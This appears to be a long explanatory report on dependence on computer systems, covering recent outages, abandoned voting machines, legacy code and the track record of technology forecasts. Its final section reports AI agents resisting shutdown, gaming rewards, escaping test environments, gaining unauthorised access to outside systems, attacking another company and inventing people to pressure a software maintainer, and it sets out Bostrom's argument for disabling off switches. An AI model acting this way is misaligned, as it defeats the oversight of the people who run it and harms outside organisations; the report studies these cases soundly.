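If Quiggin is right about the timing, there was also a limit to how much money could have been saved. He thought the evidence for a cheaper approach was sufficient early in 1999 and decisive by the middle of that year. Estimates of American spending suggest that only a quarter to a third of it fell in 1999, so most of the money had been spent before the year began. His explanation of why so few managers tried to save the rest is more convincing. Someone who recommended waiting would get little credit if nothing went wrong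 and all the blame if something did, while someone who recommended repairing everything could always say that the repairs had worked.

No government has properly studied how much was wasted. Leon Kappelman, a professor of information systems who had helped with the preparations, told Slate in 2009 that 80 to 90 per cent of the money was well spent, but this was a guess. The prediction that business systems would fail in large numbers was mostly *averted*, because programmers found and fixed thousands of faults in testing. Without the repairs, there would probably have been months of wrong bills, late payments and occasional serious harm. The prediction that electricity, water and transport would collapse *failed*, because it relied on chip failures that were never going to happen.

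### Outages since 2024

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update. The update used 21 input values, but the program that read it supplied only 20, so it tried to read the last one from memory it should not have accessed and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, and many crashed again each time they started, so they could not download the correction. Technicians had to visit many of them to delete the faulty file by hand. Repairing all 8.5 million this way, at 15 minutes each, would take more than two million hours.

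The affected computers were less than 1 per cent of the world's Windows computers, but they belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks that had paid for extra protection. Some hospitals switched to paper notes, and airline staff in India wrote boarding passes by hand. Delta Air Lines got its computers running again but had lost track of where its crews were. It cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and estimated its losses at $500 million.

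Amazon's cloud service, which rents computing to other companies, broke down on 20 October 2025 in its largest region, in northern Virginia. Two copies of an automatic program were updating the directory that computers use to find a database. The slower copy overwrote new entries with old ones, and the faster copy then deleted the old ones as out of date, which left the database with no address. Like Forster's Mending Apparatus, the automatic system could not repair itself, but Amazon still had engineers who could fix it by hand. The disruption lasted about 15 hours and affected banks, games, the messaging app Signal and some internet-connected beds.

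In November 2026 several large systems failed within a week. Microsoft's email and office services failed first, on 12 November. Microsoft (2026) traced the failure to a hidden defect that appeared only when planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak, all at once. Each condition was within normal limits, so testing any one alone might have missed the defect. Microsoft had introduced it in July, according to Constantin's *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (2026). Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that email was down for almost 24 hours but no messages were lost.

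The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all departures in the United States for more than four hours. A contractor had been replacing old copper wire with fibre at a remote site, and a newly installed router overwhelmed the agency's network, according to Richardson (2026), in *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure*. Controllers had gaps in radio and radar. Bohrer and D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Why a problem on the ground can affect flights*, report that the failure affected as many as 17 of the 22 regional control centres.

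A software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase on 16 November. On 17 November, an internal update interrupted some of Apple's services. A classified network at the National Security Agency also failed that day.

| Outage | Cause | Reach | Recovery | Manual fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Faulty update to security software | About 8.5 million computers | Most were back within about a week | Paper notes in hospitals, handwritten boarding passes |
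| Amazon, October 2025 | Two automatic processes emptied a directory entry | Well over a thousand companies | About 15 hours | Little. Most customers waited |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | Hidden defect exposed by heavy load | 74 countries | Almost 24 hours for email | Telephones and other messaging services |
| FAA, November 2026 | New router overwhelmed the network | All US departures, nearly 20,000 cancelled flights | Over four hours for the network, days for the airlines | Set procedures in the air, radios and paper on the ground |

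The FAA case is the clearest example of what a manual fallback can and can't do. Aircraft already in the air landed safely because pilots and controllers had practised procedures for losing contact. Keeping the rest on the ground was also safe, like the level-crossing gates in Quiggin's article that drop shut when the power fails. But the airlines could not work anywhere near their normal volume by hand. According to Lin's *'Walkie-talkie and paper just doesn’t cut it anymore'* (2026), ground crews who relied on radios and paper slowed the recovery. In hospitals in 2024, manual methods also kept people alive but could not maintain the normal schedule.

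Most of these failures began while someone was improving or maintaining a system. An organisation that can't switch a system off has to repair it while using it, a drawback of dependence that Butler and Forster did not mention. These repairs are becoming more hurried because AI tools now find security flaws so quickly. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the US director of national intelligence blamed the National Security Agency's outage on urgent patching after one such discovery. The agency itself cited routine maintenance.

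They also report that officials saw no sign of a link between the outages. The cluster is weak evidence that computers are becoming less reliable, because reporters who have just covered one outage look harder for the next. That week's list included a hotel chain's sign-in trouble, which would hardly have been national news in October. Quiggin noticed the same habit in 1999, when journalists watched anxiously for date errors of a kind that had probably occurred every leap year without anyone noticing.

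All of these systems came back, and their owners then repaired them and kept using them. Few customers gave up email, cloud computing or flying. One reason is that a system can be worth keeping even if a day without it is dreadful. If an office saves £1 million a year by using a system and loses £200,000 on the one day a year it fails, it is still £800,000 better off.

### Countries that went back to paper ballots

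Some organisations have removed computer systems. In 2000 Toronto dropped its bus schedule information system, which could not handle the new year, rather than repair it. In better-known cases, three European countries abandoned voting machines within a few years of one another. All three had bought machines from the Dutch company Nedap.

About nine in ten Dutch voters were using Nedap's voting machines by 2006. That October a campaign group led by the computer hacker Rop Gonggrijp showed on television that someone with a few minutes alone with a machine could replace its program and change the result. The group made the machine play chess, which the manufacturer's software supplier had doubted was possible. The group also found that a radio receiver several metres away could pick up signals from the display. The accent in one party's name changed the signal, so a listener could tell who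 was voting for that party.

The Dutch government withdrew its approval of the voting machines within a year, after a commission criticised how officials had tested and supervised them. In 2008 it decided that everyone would vote with paper and a red pencil, although counting by hand takes longer. Officials still used computers to add up the local totals, so they removed computers only from the step where an error would leave no trace. In 2013 another commission recommended machines that print a paper vote, but the government did not introduce them.

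Germany stopped using voting machines because of a lawsuit. About two million Germans had used them in the 2005 election, and Ulrich Wiesner, a physicist, and his father, a political scientist, challenged the result. In March 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without specialist knowledge. Voters can do that by watching people count ballots, but not by watching a machine print a total. The court let the 2005 result stand because it had no evidence of errors. It did not forbid all voting machines, but the existing ones could not meet its test.

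This was an unusual standard, because people use most technology without understanding it. But a miscounted election may look exactly like a correct one, unlike a faulty car engine, which people eventually notice. The court in effect required protection against the kind of unnoticed error that caused the harm in Sheffield.

Ireland bought about 7,500 electronic voting machines and tried them in a few constituencies in 2002. Shortly before they were due to be used nationwide in 2004, an independent commission said it could not vouch for their accuracy and secrecy. The government kept the machines in storage for years, gave up the project in 2009, and sold them to a recycling company in 2012 for about €70,000. The project cost about €55 million in total.

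Ireland spent the €55 million on buying voting machines, and using them would not have recovered the money. People often cite the figure as the cost of returning to paper, but that cost very little because most constituencies had never stopped using it.

Paper also suits elections because the counting can be divided among many people. At a polling station with 1,200 ballots, six people who each sorted and counted one every ten seconds would finish in a little over half an hour. A country with twice as many voters needs twice as many volunteers but no more time. Irish counts take much longer because voters rank the candidates. Elections are also rare, so volunteers are needed only occasionally, whereas a bank that returned to paper would need its clerks every day.

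India votes by machine, and in April 2024 its Supreme Court refused to order a return to paper ballots. The judges trusted the machines, which have printed a paper slip for each vote since the 2010s, and recalled that ballot boxes had been stuffed in earlier elections.

### Replacing one system with another

An organisation that removes a computer system usually has to replace it. In 2020 the US Congress required telephone companies that wanted certain federal money to remove equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, because it feared spying. This mainly affected small rural companies, which had bought the equipment because it was cheap. Congress provided $1.9 billion, but the approved claims came to about $5 billion, so each company could recover only about 40 per cent of its costs. Many did part of the work and then stopped. Congress authorised the remaining $3 billion in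 December 2024.

A rural telephone company gains very little by removing such equipment, since calls go through as before and any benefit to national security goes to the whole country, so it would be unlikely to pay for the removal itself. Both the problem and the solution resemble those of the British coal wagons. An authority that could act for everyone had to intervene and find the money.

In 2003 Munich's city council decided to move its office computers from Microsoft Windows to Linux, a free operating system, and by 2013 about 15,000 had switched. The city said it had saved more than €10 million, but staff complained about faults and about difficulty exchanging documents with people who used Microsoft's programs. In 2017 the council voted to return to Windows, at an estimated cost of nearly €50 million.

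The two sides still disagree about why Munich went back to Microsoft. Supporters of Linux blame a mayor who liked Microsoft, and they cite a report in which consultants criticised how the city organised its computing more than they criticised Linux. Opponents say that a city can't comfortably use different software from everyone it deals with. Their explanation is an example of increasing returns to adoption, but the supporters' explanation may also be true. In either case, a large city government changed its operating system twice in about fifteen years, which is evidence against the idea that customers can never leave Microsoft.

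The German state of Schleswig-Holstein is now trying again. In 2024 its government decided to replace Microsoft's office programs with free ones on about 30,000 computers, and to replace Windows later. By October 2025 it had moved more than 40,000 mailboxes, and courts and police had complained about disruptions. By the end of that year nearly 80 per cent of its workplaces outside the tax offices had the new office programs. The state expected to save over €15 million in licence fees in 2026 and to spend €9 million on the change that year. If those figures are right, the savings would cover the spending in about seven months, though the figures may leave out the time employees lose learning the new programs. The remaining workplaces are harder to switch because they use specialised programs that work only with Microsoft's.

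### Programs too old to replace

American government agencies still run programs from the 1960s and 1970s, many of them in COBOL, a programming language from 1959. The tax agency's main file of individual taxpayers dates from the 1960s. The agency started trying to replace it around 2000 and was still using it in 2025. The Social Security Administration has more than 60 million lines of COBOL. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, named the ten old systems that most needed replacing, which together cost about $337 million a year to run. By early 2025 the agencies had modernised only three.

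The main difficulty is that these programs contain decades of tax and benefit rules, not that they are old. In places, the code is the only complete record of how officials apply those rules. A new program has to reproduce every rule, including the ones nobody remembers. Suppose the payroll director runs a new system alongside the old one for a month, and 1 per cent of her 3,000 payslips differ. Somebody must then investigate 30 cases and decide which program is wrong in each. At the same rate, an agency that pays 70 million people would have 700,000 cases to investigate.

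AI models can now translate old code much faster than people can, which should make this work cheaper, but people still have to resolve the differences between the old and new programs. Programmers already rewrite parts of these programs after every new tax law, but agencies have found it hard to replace them entirely.

The old programs also get blamed for more than they cause. In April 2020, when millions of Americans lost their jobs, New Jersey's governor appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL because the state's unemployment system could not keep up. But in several states, the newer websites in front of the old programs caused at least part of the delay.

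### What made removal possible

| System | Time in use | Cost | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch voting machines | Over a decade of wide use | The machines, plus slower counts | Paper and red pencil |
| German voting machines | About ten years | The machines | Paper |
| Irish voting machines | Trials in 2002 only | About €55 million, nearly all spent before the decision | Paper, which most voters had never stopped using |
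| Huawei and ZTE equipment in US networks | Up to about ten years before the law | About $5 billion | Equipment from other makers |
| Linux in Munich | About ten years | Nearly €50 million (estimate) | Windows |
| Microsoft office programs in Schleswig-Holstein | Decades | €9 million in 2026 (estimate) | Free software, still in progress |
| US tax agency's main file | About sixty years | Over two decades of unfinished work | None yet |

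In every successful case, someone with authority over all the users made the decision. A court, a parliament or a council could order everyone to change at once, so nobody had to be the first to leave. But that authority did not guarantee a quick change. Congress ordered rural companies to remove their equipment, then had to wait as the companies ran out of money, and tax officials have wanted to replace their main file for 25 years.

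How long a system had been in use mattered less than Collingridge's dilemma would suggest. The Dutch had used voting machines widely for over a decade, yet gave them up within about a year of deciding to, because hardly anything else relied on them. A voting machine produces a few totals on election night, which officials can also get by counting paper ballots. The tax agency's file, by contrast, exchanges data with banks, employers and other agencies all year round, and each of those connections would have to keep working during the change.

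Of the systems in the table, only the voting machines were replaced by a method without computers, and the Dutch still used computers to add up their paper votes. These cases are evidence against the claim that an institution can never get rid of a particular system, but they give almost no support to the idea that a modern government could do without computers. Elections could return to paper because voters and officials still knew how to use it and the law still provided for it.

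## Forecasts with dates and how they scored

Westin's scenario for 1975 is easy to check because he named the year. Few of the people who expected machines to escape human control gave a date. The predictions that did have dates, along with professional forecasters' long lists of future inventions, are the best evidence of how far ahead anyone has been able to predict.

### Henry Adams's two dates

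The American historian Henry Adams thought progress followed a law he could calculate. In *A Law of Acceleration*, written in 1904, he estimated that the power people got from coal had doubled every ten years since 1840. If progress kept up its pace, he wrote, Americans alive in 2000 would be able to control "unlimited power". He was less sure about the years before that, writing that the human mind had kept up with new forces so far, but now "it would need to jump".

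Ten more doublings would have multiplied coal power about 1,000 times by 2000. World coal output grew about sixfold, and more efficient power stations made up only a small part of the difference.

Adams gave exact dates in a 1909 essay, later collected in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He divided the history of thought into phases and supposed that each phase's length in years was the square root of the one before. The mechanical phase had lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, so the electric phase would last about 17 years and the phase after it about four, which would "bring Thought to the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, the next two phases would take 20 years and about four and a half, and thought would reach its limit around 2025.

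The square-root rule gives different answers in different units. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, whose square root is 60, so the electric phase would last five years instead of 17. Adams also left open what would happen at the limit, which might be a long standstill or human control of "cosmic forces". Both dates failed. He deserves no credit for 2025, even though AI was advancing quickly then, because it was his fallback date and he had no good reason for either.

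### Simon, Dreyfus and Vinge

In a 1965 book, Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. By 1985 they still could not. In 1957 he and his colleague Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Simon's forecast about society in the 1965 book was more accurate. He expected people to keep jobs that involve rough physical surroundings or dealing with others face to face, which was a fair description of 1985.

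His confidence was normal among experts. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examine the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop on artificial intelligence. John McCarthy and three colleagues thought ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as using language or getting machines to improve themselves. The four had good credentials and had broken the problem into sensible parts, so an outsider had good reason to believe them.

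In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in computing, compared AI research to alchemy. He correctly predicted that the early successes would stall, and he gave good reasons, such as the ambiguity of ordinary language. But he also suggested that digital computers might be near their limit, which was badly wrong. Dreyfus was the better forecaster over the next twenty years, but Simon was better over the next sixty, and no one in 1965 could have predicted this from their credentials.

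Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, chose a longer period, predicting in a 1993 paper for NASA that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. As Fisher and Severini explain, he gave three reasons: technological progress was accelerating; intelligent machines would design better ones, as Good had argued; and whoever built them first would gain so much that nobody would hold back. The third reason concerns control because it implies that no government or company could stop the process alone.

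Vinge was right that superhuman intelligence would not arrive before 2005. It still had not arrived when his thirty years ended in 2023, though he could have said that the means to create it existed by then and only the work remained. The rest of his window is *undecided* until the end of 2030. A 25-year window is easier to hit than a single year, but most experts in 1993 would have thought even 2030 too early.

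### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the military strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. Richard Albright had eight experts grade these forecasts and reported the results in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). They rated each one from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

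About 45 per cent of the forecasts passed overall. About 80 per cent of those in computers and communication did, but no more than half did in any other field. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and "pervasive business use of computers". Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst-rated.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, asks how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on the list, which is ambiguous. But they also gave a second list of 25 less likely innovations, which they called even bets "give or take a factor of five". The top of that range, odds of five to one in favour, is a probability of 83 per cent, so they must have thought the items on the first list more likely than that. If so, they were far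 too confident.

Muehlhauser adds that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same 100 items, so we can't tell how much foresight the correct ones took. Businesses were already buying computers quickly then, so predicting that they would buy more was not very risky.

A larger study, Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, used stricter rules. It took forecasts for at least ten years ahead from 16 reports, including *The Year 2000*, and was able to check 435 of them. A forecast counted as right only if the predicted date was off by no more than 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and that date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 therefore passed if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Random guessing would have succeeded about 21 per cent of the time.

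| Subject | Forecasts checked | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 135 | 41% |
| Natural resources | 25 | 40% |
| Technology | 128 | 37% |
| Energy | 32 | 31% |
| Environment | 24 | about 30% |
| Economy | 91 | 18% |

Forecasts that extended a measured trend were right 48 per cent of the time, and those from panels of experts 16 per cent. Forecasts for more than twenty years ahead did no worse than those for ten. The expert panels scored below the rate for guessing, and the statistical test could show only that a method was worse than guessing. Mullins's conclusion that every method beat guessing therefore does not follow for the panels.

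### Kurzweil grades himself

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has made more dated predictions about computers than almost anyone. He bases them on his "law of accelerating returns", the claim that information technologies improve exponentially. Each technology eventually levels off, but by then another has replaced it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes.

Kurzweil described the world of 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 predictions for that year and judged only three wrong. Armstrong and colleagues split the same forecasts into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to grade them, giving each until 2011 to come true. The volunteers made 531 assessments.

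| Grade | Kurzweil's own grading | Volunteers' assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78% | 27% |
| Essentially correct, or weakly true | 8% | 15% |
| Partly correct, or weakly false | 12% | 14% |
| Wrong | 2% | 32% |
| Impossible to classify | none | 11% |

Much of the gap comes from how generously one reads each prediction. Kurzweil had written that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this correct because people carried phones in their pockets and clipped music players to their shirts. He had also predicted telephones that translate speech. None was on sale in June 2009, but translation apps appeared by the end of the year, and he thought being a little late should hardly count against him. His argument is reasonable for the telephones, though the first apps worked poorly. His claim about clothing is much weaker, because a phone carried in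 a pocket is not embedded in the clothing.

The volunteers' figures also depend heavily on one person, who graded all 172 statements and so supplied almost a third of the assessments. Armstrong and colleagues still consider 42 per cent impressive, because many of the predictions were specific. A stricter grader assessed 59 predictions from a Wikipedia list covering several decades and accepted only four, or 7 per cent. The lists differ, so the scores of 86, 42 and 7 per cent are not directly comparable, but a range this wide means that most of the forecaster's predictions were too loosely worded to grade.

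Kurzweil's most accurate forecasts were about computing. He expected a computer to beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to human life expectancy every year, but by 2011 it was adding a few months a year at most. His best-known forecasts are that machines will match human intelligence by 2029 and that human and machine intelligence will merge in the mid-2040s, which he calls the Singularity. Both are *undecided*, though the first looks much less eccentric now than it did in 1999.

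### Are computers easier to predict than people?

Albright's results suggest that forecasters are better at predicting what computers will be able to do than what society will do with them, although one of the best-rated forecasts in his study, the pervasive use of computers in business, was about society. Mullins's study supports only a narrower claim, because technology forecasts did no better than population forecasts, and only the economy was clearly harder to predict than the rest.

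Forecasts of machine intelligence, which concern only what computers can do, have also gone badly. Armstrong and colleagues analysed 95 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, of when AI would match people. The predicted dates varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 26 years, and experts agreed with one another no more than amateurs did. Over a third of the predictions put the event 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made.

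Computing hardware was the easy part to forecast. From the 1960s, the number of components on a chip doubled about every two years. At that rate, a large error in estimating the computing power a task needs causes only a modest error in the predicted date. If someone thinks a task needs a computer 1,000 times more powerful than today's, but it really needs one 10,000 times more powerful, the extra factor of ten adds less than seven years.

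Armstrong and colleagues explain the difference by separating "grind" from "insight". Engineers can estimate how long steady work will take, but nobody can predict when a new idea will come. Their example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, and they asked how anyone could predict when it would be solved. Mathematicians solved it in November 2026 with the help of AI. If computers can supply some of the insight, the distinction becomes less clear, and forecasts based on computing power may work better for AI than they used to.

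To predict what people will do with a technology, a forecaster usually has to be right about whether it will work, whether people will want it at the price, and whether the law will allow it. If the forecaster has an 80 per cent chance of being right about each, and the three are independent, the chance of being right about all of them is only 51 per cent. The American telephone company AT&T showed a working video telephone in 1964 and sold the service from 1970, but hardly anyone bought it. A forecast that people would be using video telephones by 1970 would have been right that the device would work, but about forty years too early in expecting people to use it.

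### Joy, Kaczynski and drifting into dependence

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made both kinds of prediction in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an article for Wired in April 2000. He expected that by 2030 manufacturers would be able to build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. This is already largely true of AI chips, which do around a million times as many calculations a second as those computers did, though less precisely.

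The prediction about society came from a passage that Joy had found in Kurzweil's book. Joy found it persuasive before he turned the page and saw that the author was Theodore Kaczynski, who had killed three people with homemade bombs in a campaign against industrial society. Armstrong and colleagues recommend imagining that somebody else wrote a prediction before judging it, and one of the people they suggest is, by chance, Kaczynski. The argument deserves the same treatment in reverse. It runs roughly as follows:

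1. People will not hand power to machines deliberately, and machines will not seize it.
2. As society becomes more complicated and machines more intelligent, people will let machines make more decisions, because the machines' decisions bring better results.
3. Eventually the decisions needed to keep society running will be so complex that people can no longer make them sensibly.
4. At that point machines will be in effective control. People will depend on them so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide".

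Kaczynski also considered a future in which people stay in charge of the machines. In that future, he expected a small elite to control the large systems and no longer need anyone else's work.

The drift argument improves on Butler's because it doesn't require machines to have purposes, and it adds a reason why people would lose the ability to decide for themselves. Its weak point is the last step because, as with Butler's argument, people can need machines without being ruled by them. The payroll director can't give up her computer, but she can still correct a payslip. She loses control only when she can no longer tell which payslips are wrong, so the argument depends mostly on step 3. It also assumes that nobody will use one machine to check another or keep some decisions simple enough for people to make.

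Kaczynski gave no date, so the prediction is *undecided*, but we can check its steps separately. People hand decisions to software because it gives better results, as he described in step 2, and they were doing this long before modern AI. A society that could not make its essential decisions without machines would confirm step 3, but nobody has shown that any country has reached that point.

Joy concluded that people should give up the most dangerous research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Governments and companies did not follow his advice, so if the danger doesn't appear, it will be hard to credit his warning.

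### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

The best-known current forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a research group that wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027* and revises its dates every few months. One milestone it forecasts is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for this milestone, the date by which he thinks it is as likely as not to have happened, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In mid-2026 the group reported only slightly earlier dates but somewhat more confidence in its model.

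The group's "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of November 2026 made a much larger revision. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development a lot. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one leading company, which is an early stage of the process Good described.

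These forecasts have some advantages over the 95 that Armstrong and colleagues studied. They concern the next year or two, so the forecasters will soon find out whether they were wrong. They also rest partly on a measured trend. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how many hours a skilled person would need for the longest tasks that a model can complete half the time. In November 2026 METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours and that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months.

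Even a good trend leaves the date uncertain. Getting from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes a little over six doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach it in September 2028. At seven months per doubling, the rate METR had estimated in early 2025, they would reach it in the middle of 2030. Most of METR's tasks are software tasks, and many have answers a computer can check, so a model could reach a working year on them and still struggle with the vaguer parts of a researcher's job.

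Fisher and Severini argue that disputes over such dates are disputes about history. They say anyone who predicts that AI will transform society has to answer three questions: whether something non-biological can be intelligent, how long a period of history predictions may be based on, and whether innovation will outrun the obstacles to it. They think science can't settle any of these. An engineer can't tell from how today's systems work whether a century-long upward trend will continue.

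This describes Adams and Kurzweil well. Kurzweil traces his law back to the Big Bang, but a second Black Death, or an industrial revolution in ancient Greece, would very likely have changed the curve. Some sceptics make the same mistake with a different curve. Theodore Modis, who argues that growth always levels off, fitted such a curve to internet use in 2005 and expected it to settle at about 72 per cent, but use in the United States has passed 90 per cent.

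Fisher and Severini also raise a fair objection to surveys of AI experts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's reasoning in *Superintelligence* (2014) and relied instead on polls in which experts expected human-level AI by mid-century. But most respondents came from conferences run by the pollsters, and many experts had probably already absorbed ideas like Kurzweil's.

The argument fits the newest forecasts less well. Whether a machine is truly intelligent matters little if it can do the research, and companies can test that. The obstacles can also be partly measured. Fisher and Severini cite economists who found that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so keeping up the same pace takes twice as many researchers. That would be a serious obstacle if all researchers were human, but it is a small one if AI companies can double the amount of research done by machines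 every year, unless experiments or computer chips become the bottleneck.

The AI Futures Project's condition about a slowdown will make its forecast harder to score. If 2027 ends without AI that can replace the best researchers, the group could say that someone slowed development. Counting the forecast as *averted* rather than *failed* would require a record of which companies held back, for how long, and what they would otherwise have built.

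## AI systems acting outside their instructions, 2014 to the present

Predicting when AI will surpass people doesn't settle whether people could still stop it. Turing assumed that the most intelligent party would end up in charge but didn't explain why. The philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to explain why in *Superintelligence* (2014), restating the old warning as an argument that critics could examine step by step.

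### Bostrom's argument

In outline, it runs as follows:

1. A machine can be highly capable and have almost any final goal, even a trivial one such as making paper clips.
2. Some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. They include staying switched on, keeping the final goal unchanged and acquiring resources.
3. A capable machine that plans ahead will therefore usually have a reason to resist people who try to stop or correct it.
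4. While it is weaker than its makers, it also has a reason to behave well until it no longer needs their approval. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had argued for something like the second step in 2008. The argument holds even if the machine has no desire to live. Suppose an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) has to write a report and succeeds 90 per cent of the time if it keeps running. If there is a 20 per cent chance that its operator will switch it off halfway, its overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent. Disabling the switch first raises that chance back to 90 per cent.

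The argument that a machine will disable its off switch holds only if nothing in the machine's goal counts against doing so. "The Off-Switch Game" (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues, describes an exception. Suppose a machine estimates that its plan has a 60 per cent chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 40 per cent chance of losing her 10. If it goes ahead regardless, the expected gain is 6 − 4 = 2 points. If it lets her veto a bad plan, the expected gain is 6 points, so the machine has a reason to leave the switch alone.

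The machine loses its reason to ask the owner if it is confident enough and the owner makes mistakes. With 99 per cent confidence and an owner who judges wrongly one time in 50, the machine's expected score is 9.8 points if it goes ahead and about 9.7 if it asks. Bostrom's "almost any goal" claim therefore holds for machines that are sure what they are supposed to achieve, but engineers may be able to build machines that are unsure.

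Bostrom divided the possible remedies into limits on what a machine can do, such as a sealed environment or an off switch, and methods of shaping what it tries to do. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) reports general agreement that limits are temporary at best. He also argues that people can never fully control an advanced AI, and that partial control isn't enough when humanity's survival is at stake. But he quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who pointed out that a claim of impossibility covers every design anyone will ever think of, so a single working design would refute it.

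### Pinker's objection

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks such fears confuse intelligence with motivation. In his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he writes, "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He argues that humans combine intelligence with a drive to dominate because they evolved by natural selection, and that a machine need not have that drive.

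This is a good objection to Butler's ruling machines, but not to Bostrom's argument, whose first premise is that intelligence and goals are separate. The agent in the example disables the switch for the sake of the report and has no interest in dominating anyone.

Pinker has a better objection to scenarios of accidental disaster. He calls them "self-refuting" because they assume that engineers would be brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge untested, and that the machine could rewire brains but couldn't work out what its makers meant.

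The usual reply to the second half is that a system can understand an instruction without acting on it. A tax adviser may know exactly what parliament intended and still recommend the loophole. On testing, Pinker rightly points out that safety measures have cut deaths in industry, homes and transport by more than 95 per cent since their peaks. But engineers achieved this by studying accidents, which works only when people notice and survive them. A machine that behaved well only while it was weak would also pass its tests.

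Pinker wrote that AI systems could not reason abstractly and that none had made a move toward taking over the lab. The first claim is out of date. No AI has taken over a lab since, but several have got out of their test environments.

### Early experiments

In 2016 OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game, rewarding it for points. It learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, while crashing into other boats and catching fire. It scored about 20 per cent more than human players without ever finishing the race. The program optimised for the stated goal instead of the intended one, the same fault as in Wiener's bottle factory.

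In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether AI models resist being switched off. They gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before the models finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, despite an explicit instruction to allow it.

Two researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the models stopped resisting when the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority over the maths. The models may have resisted only because they gave priority to the wrong instruction, so the experiment is poor evidence of a survival instinct, though Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on one. The finding also suggests that clearer instructions can sometimes solve the problem.

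### Agents on the open internet in 2026

In July 2026 thousands of OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test environment, and hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). According to Scientific American, the agents were taking a test of hacking ability and trying to get its hidden answers. OpenAI had loosened the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

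The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI staff spotted one escape by the agents and cleaned up the affected system, but the agents broke out again two days later and nobody noticed. Staff shut them down only after the agents had hacked another company.

OpenAI also did not report everything it knew. Earlier in the year, its agents had taken over a disused German wiki, which OpenAI confirmed only after Reuters had reported it (Nolan, 2026). Outside researchers found about 17,000 posts on the site, which had received some 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

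Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 old transcripts and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts the search had missed.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a cyber security challenge 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave them internet access and turned off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer who reviewed it. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

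Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none, but they had only 44 runs between them, too few to rule out a rate of several per cent.

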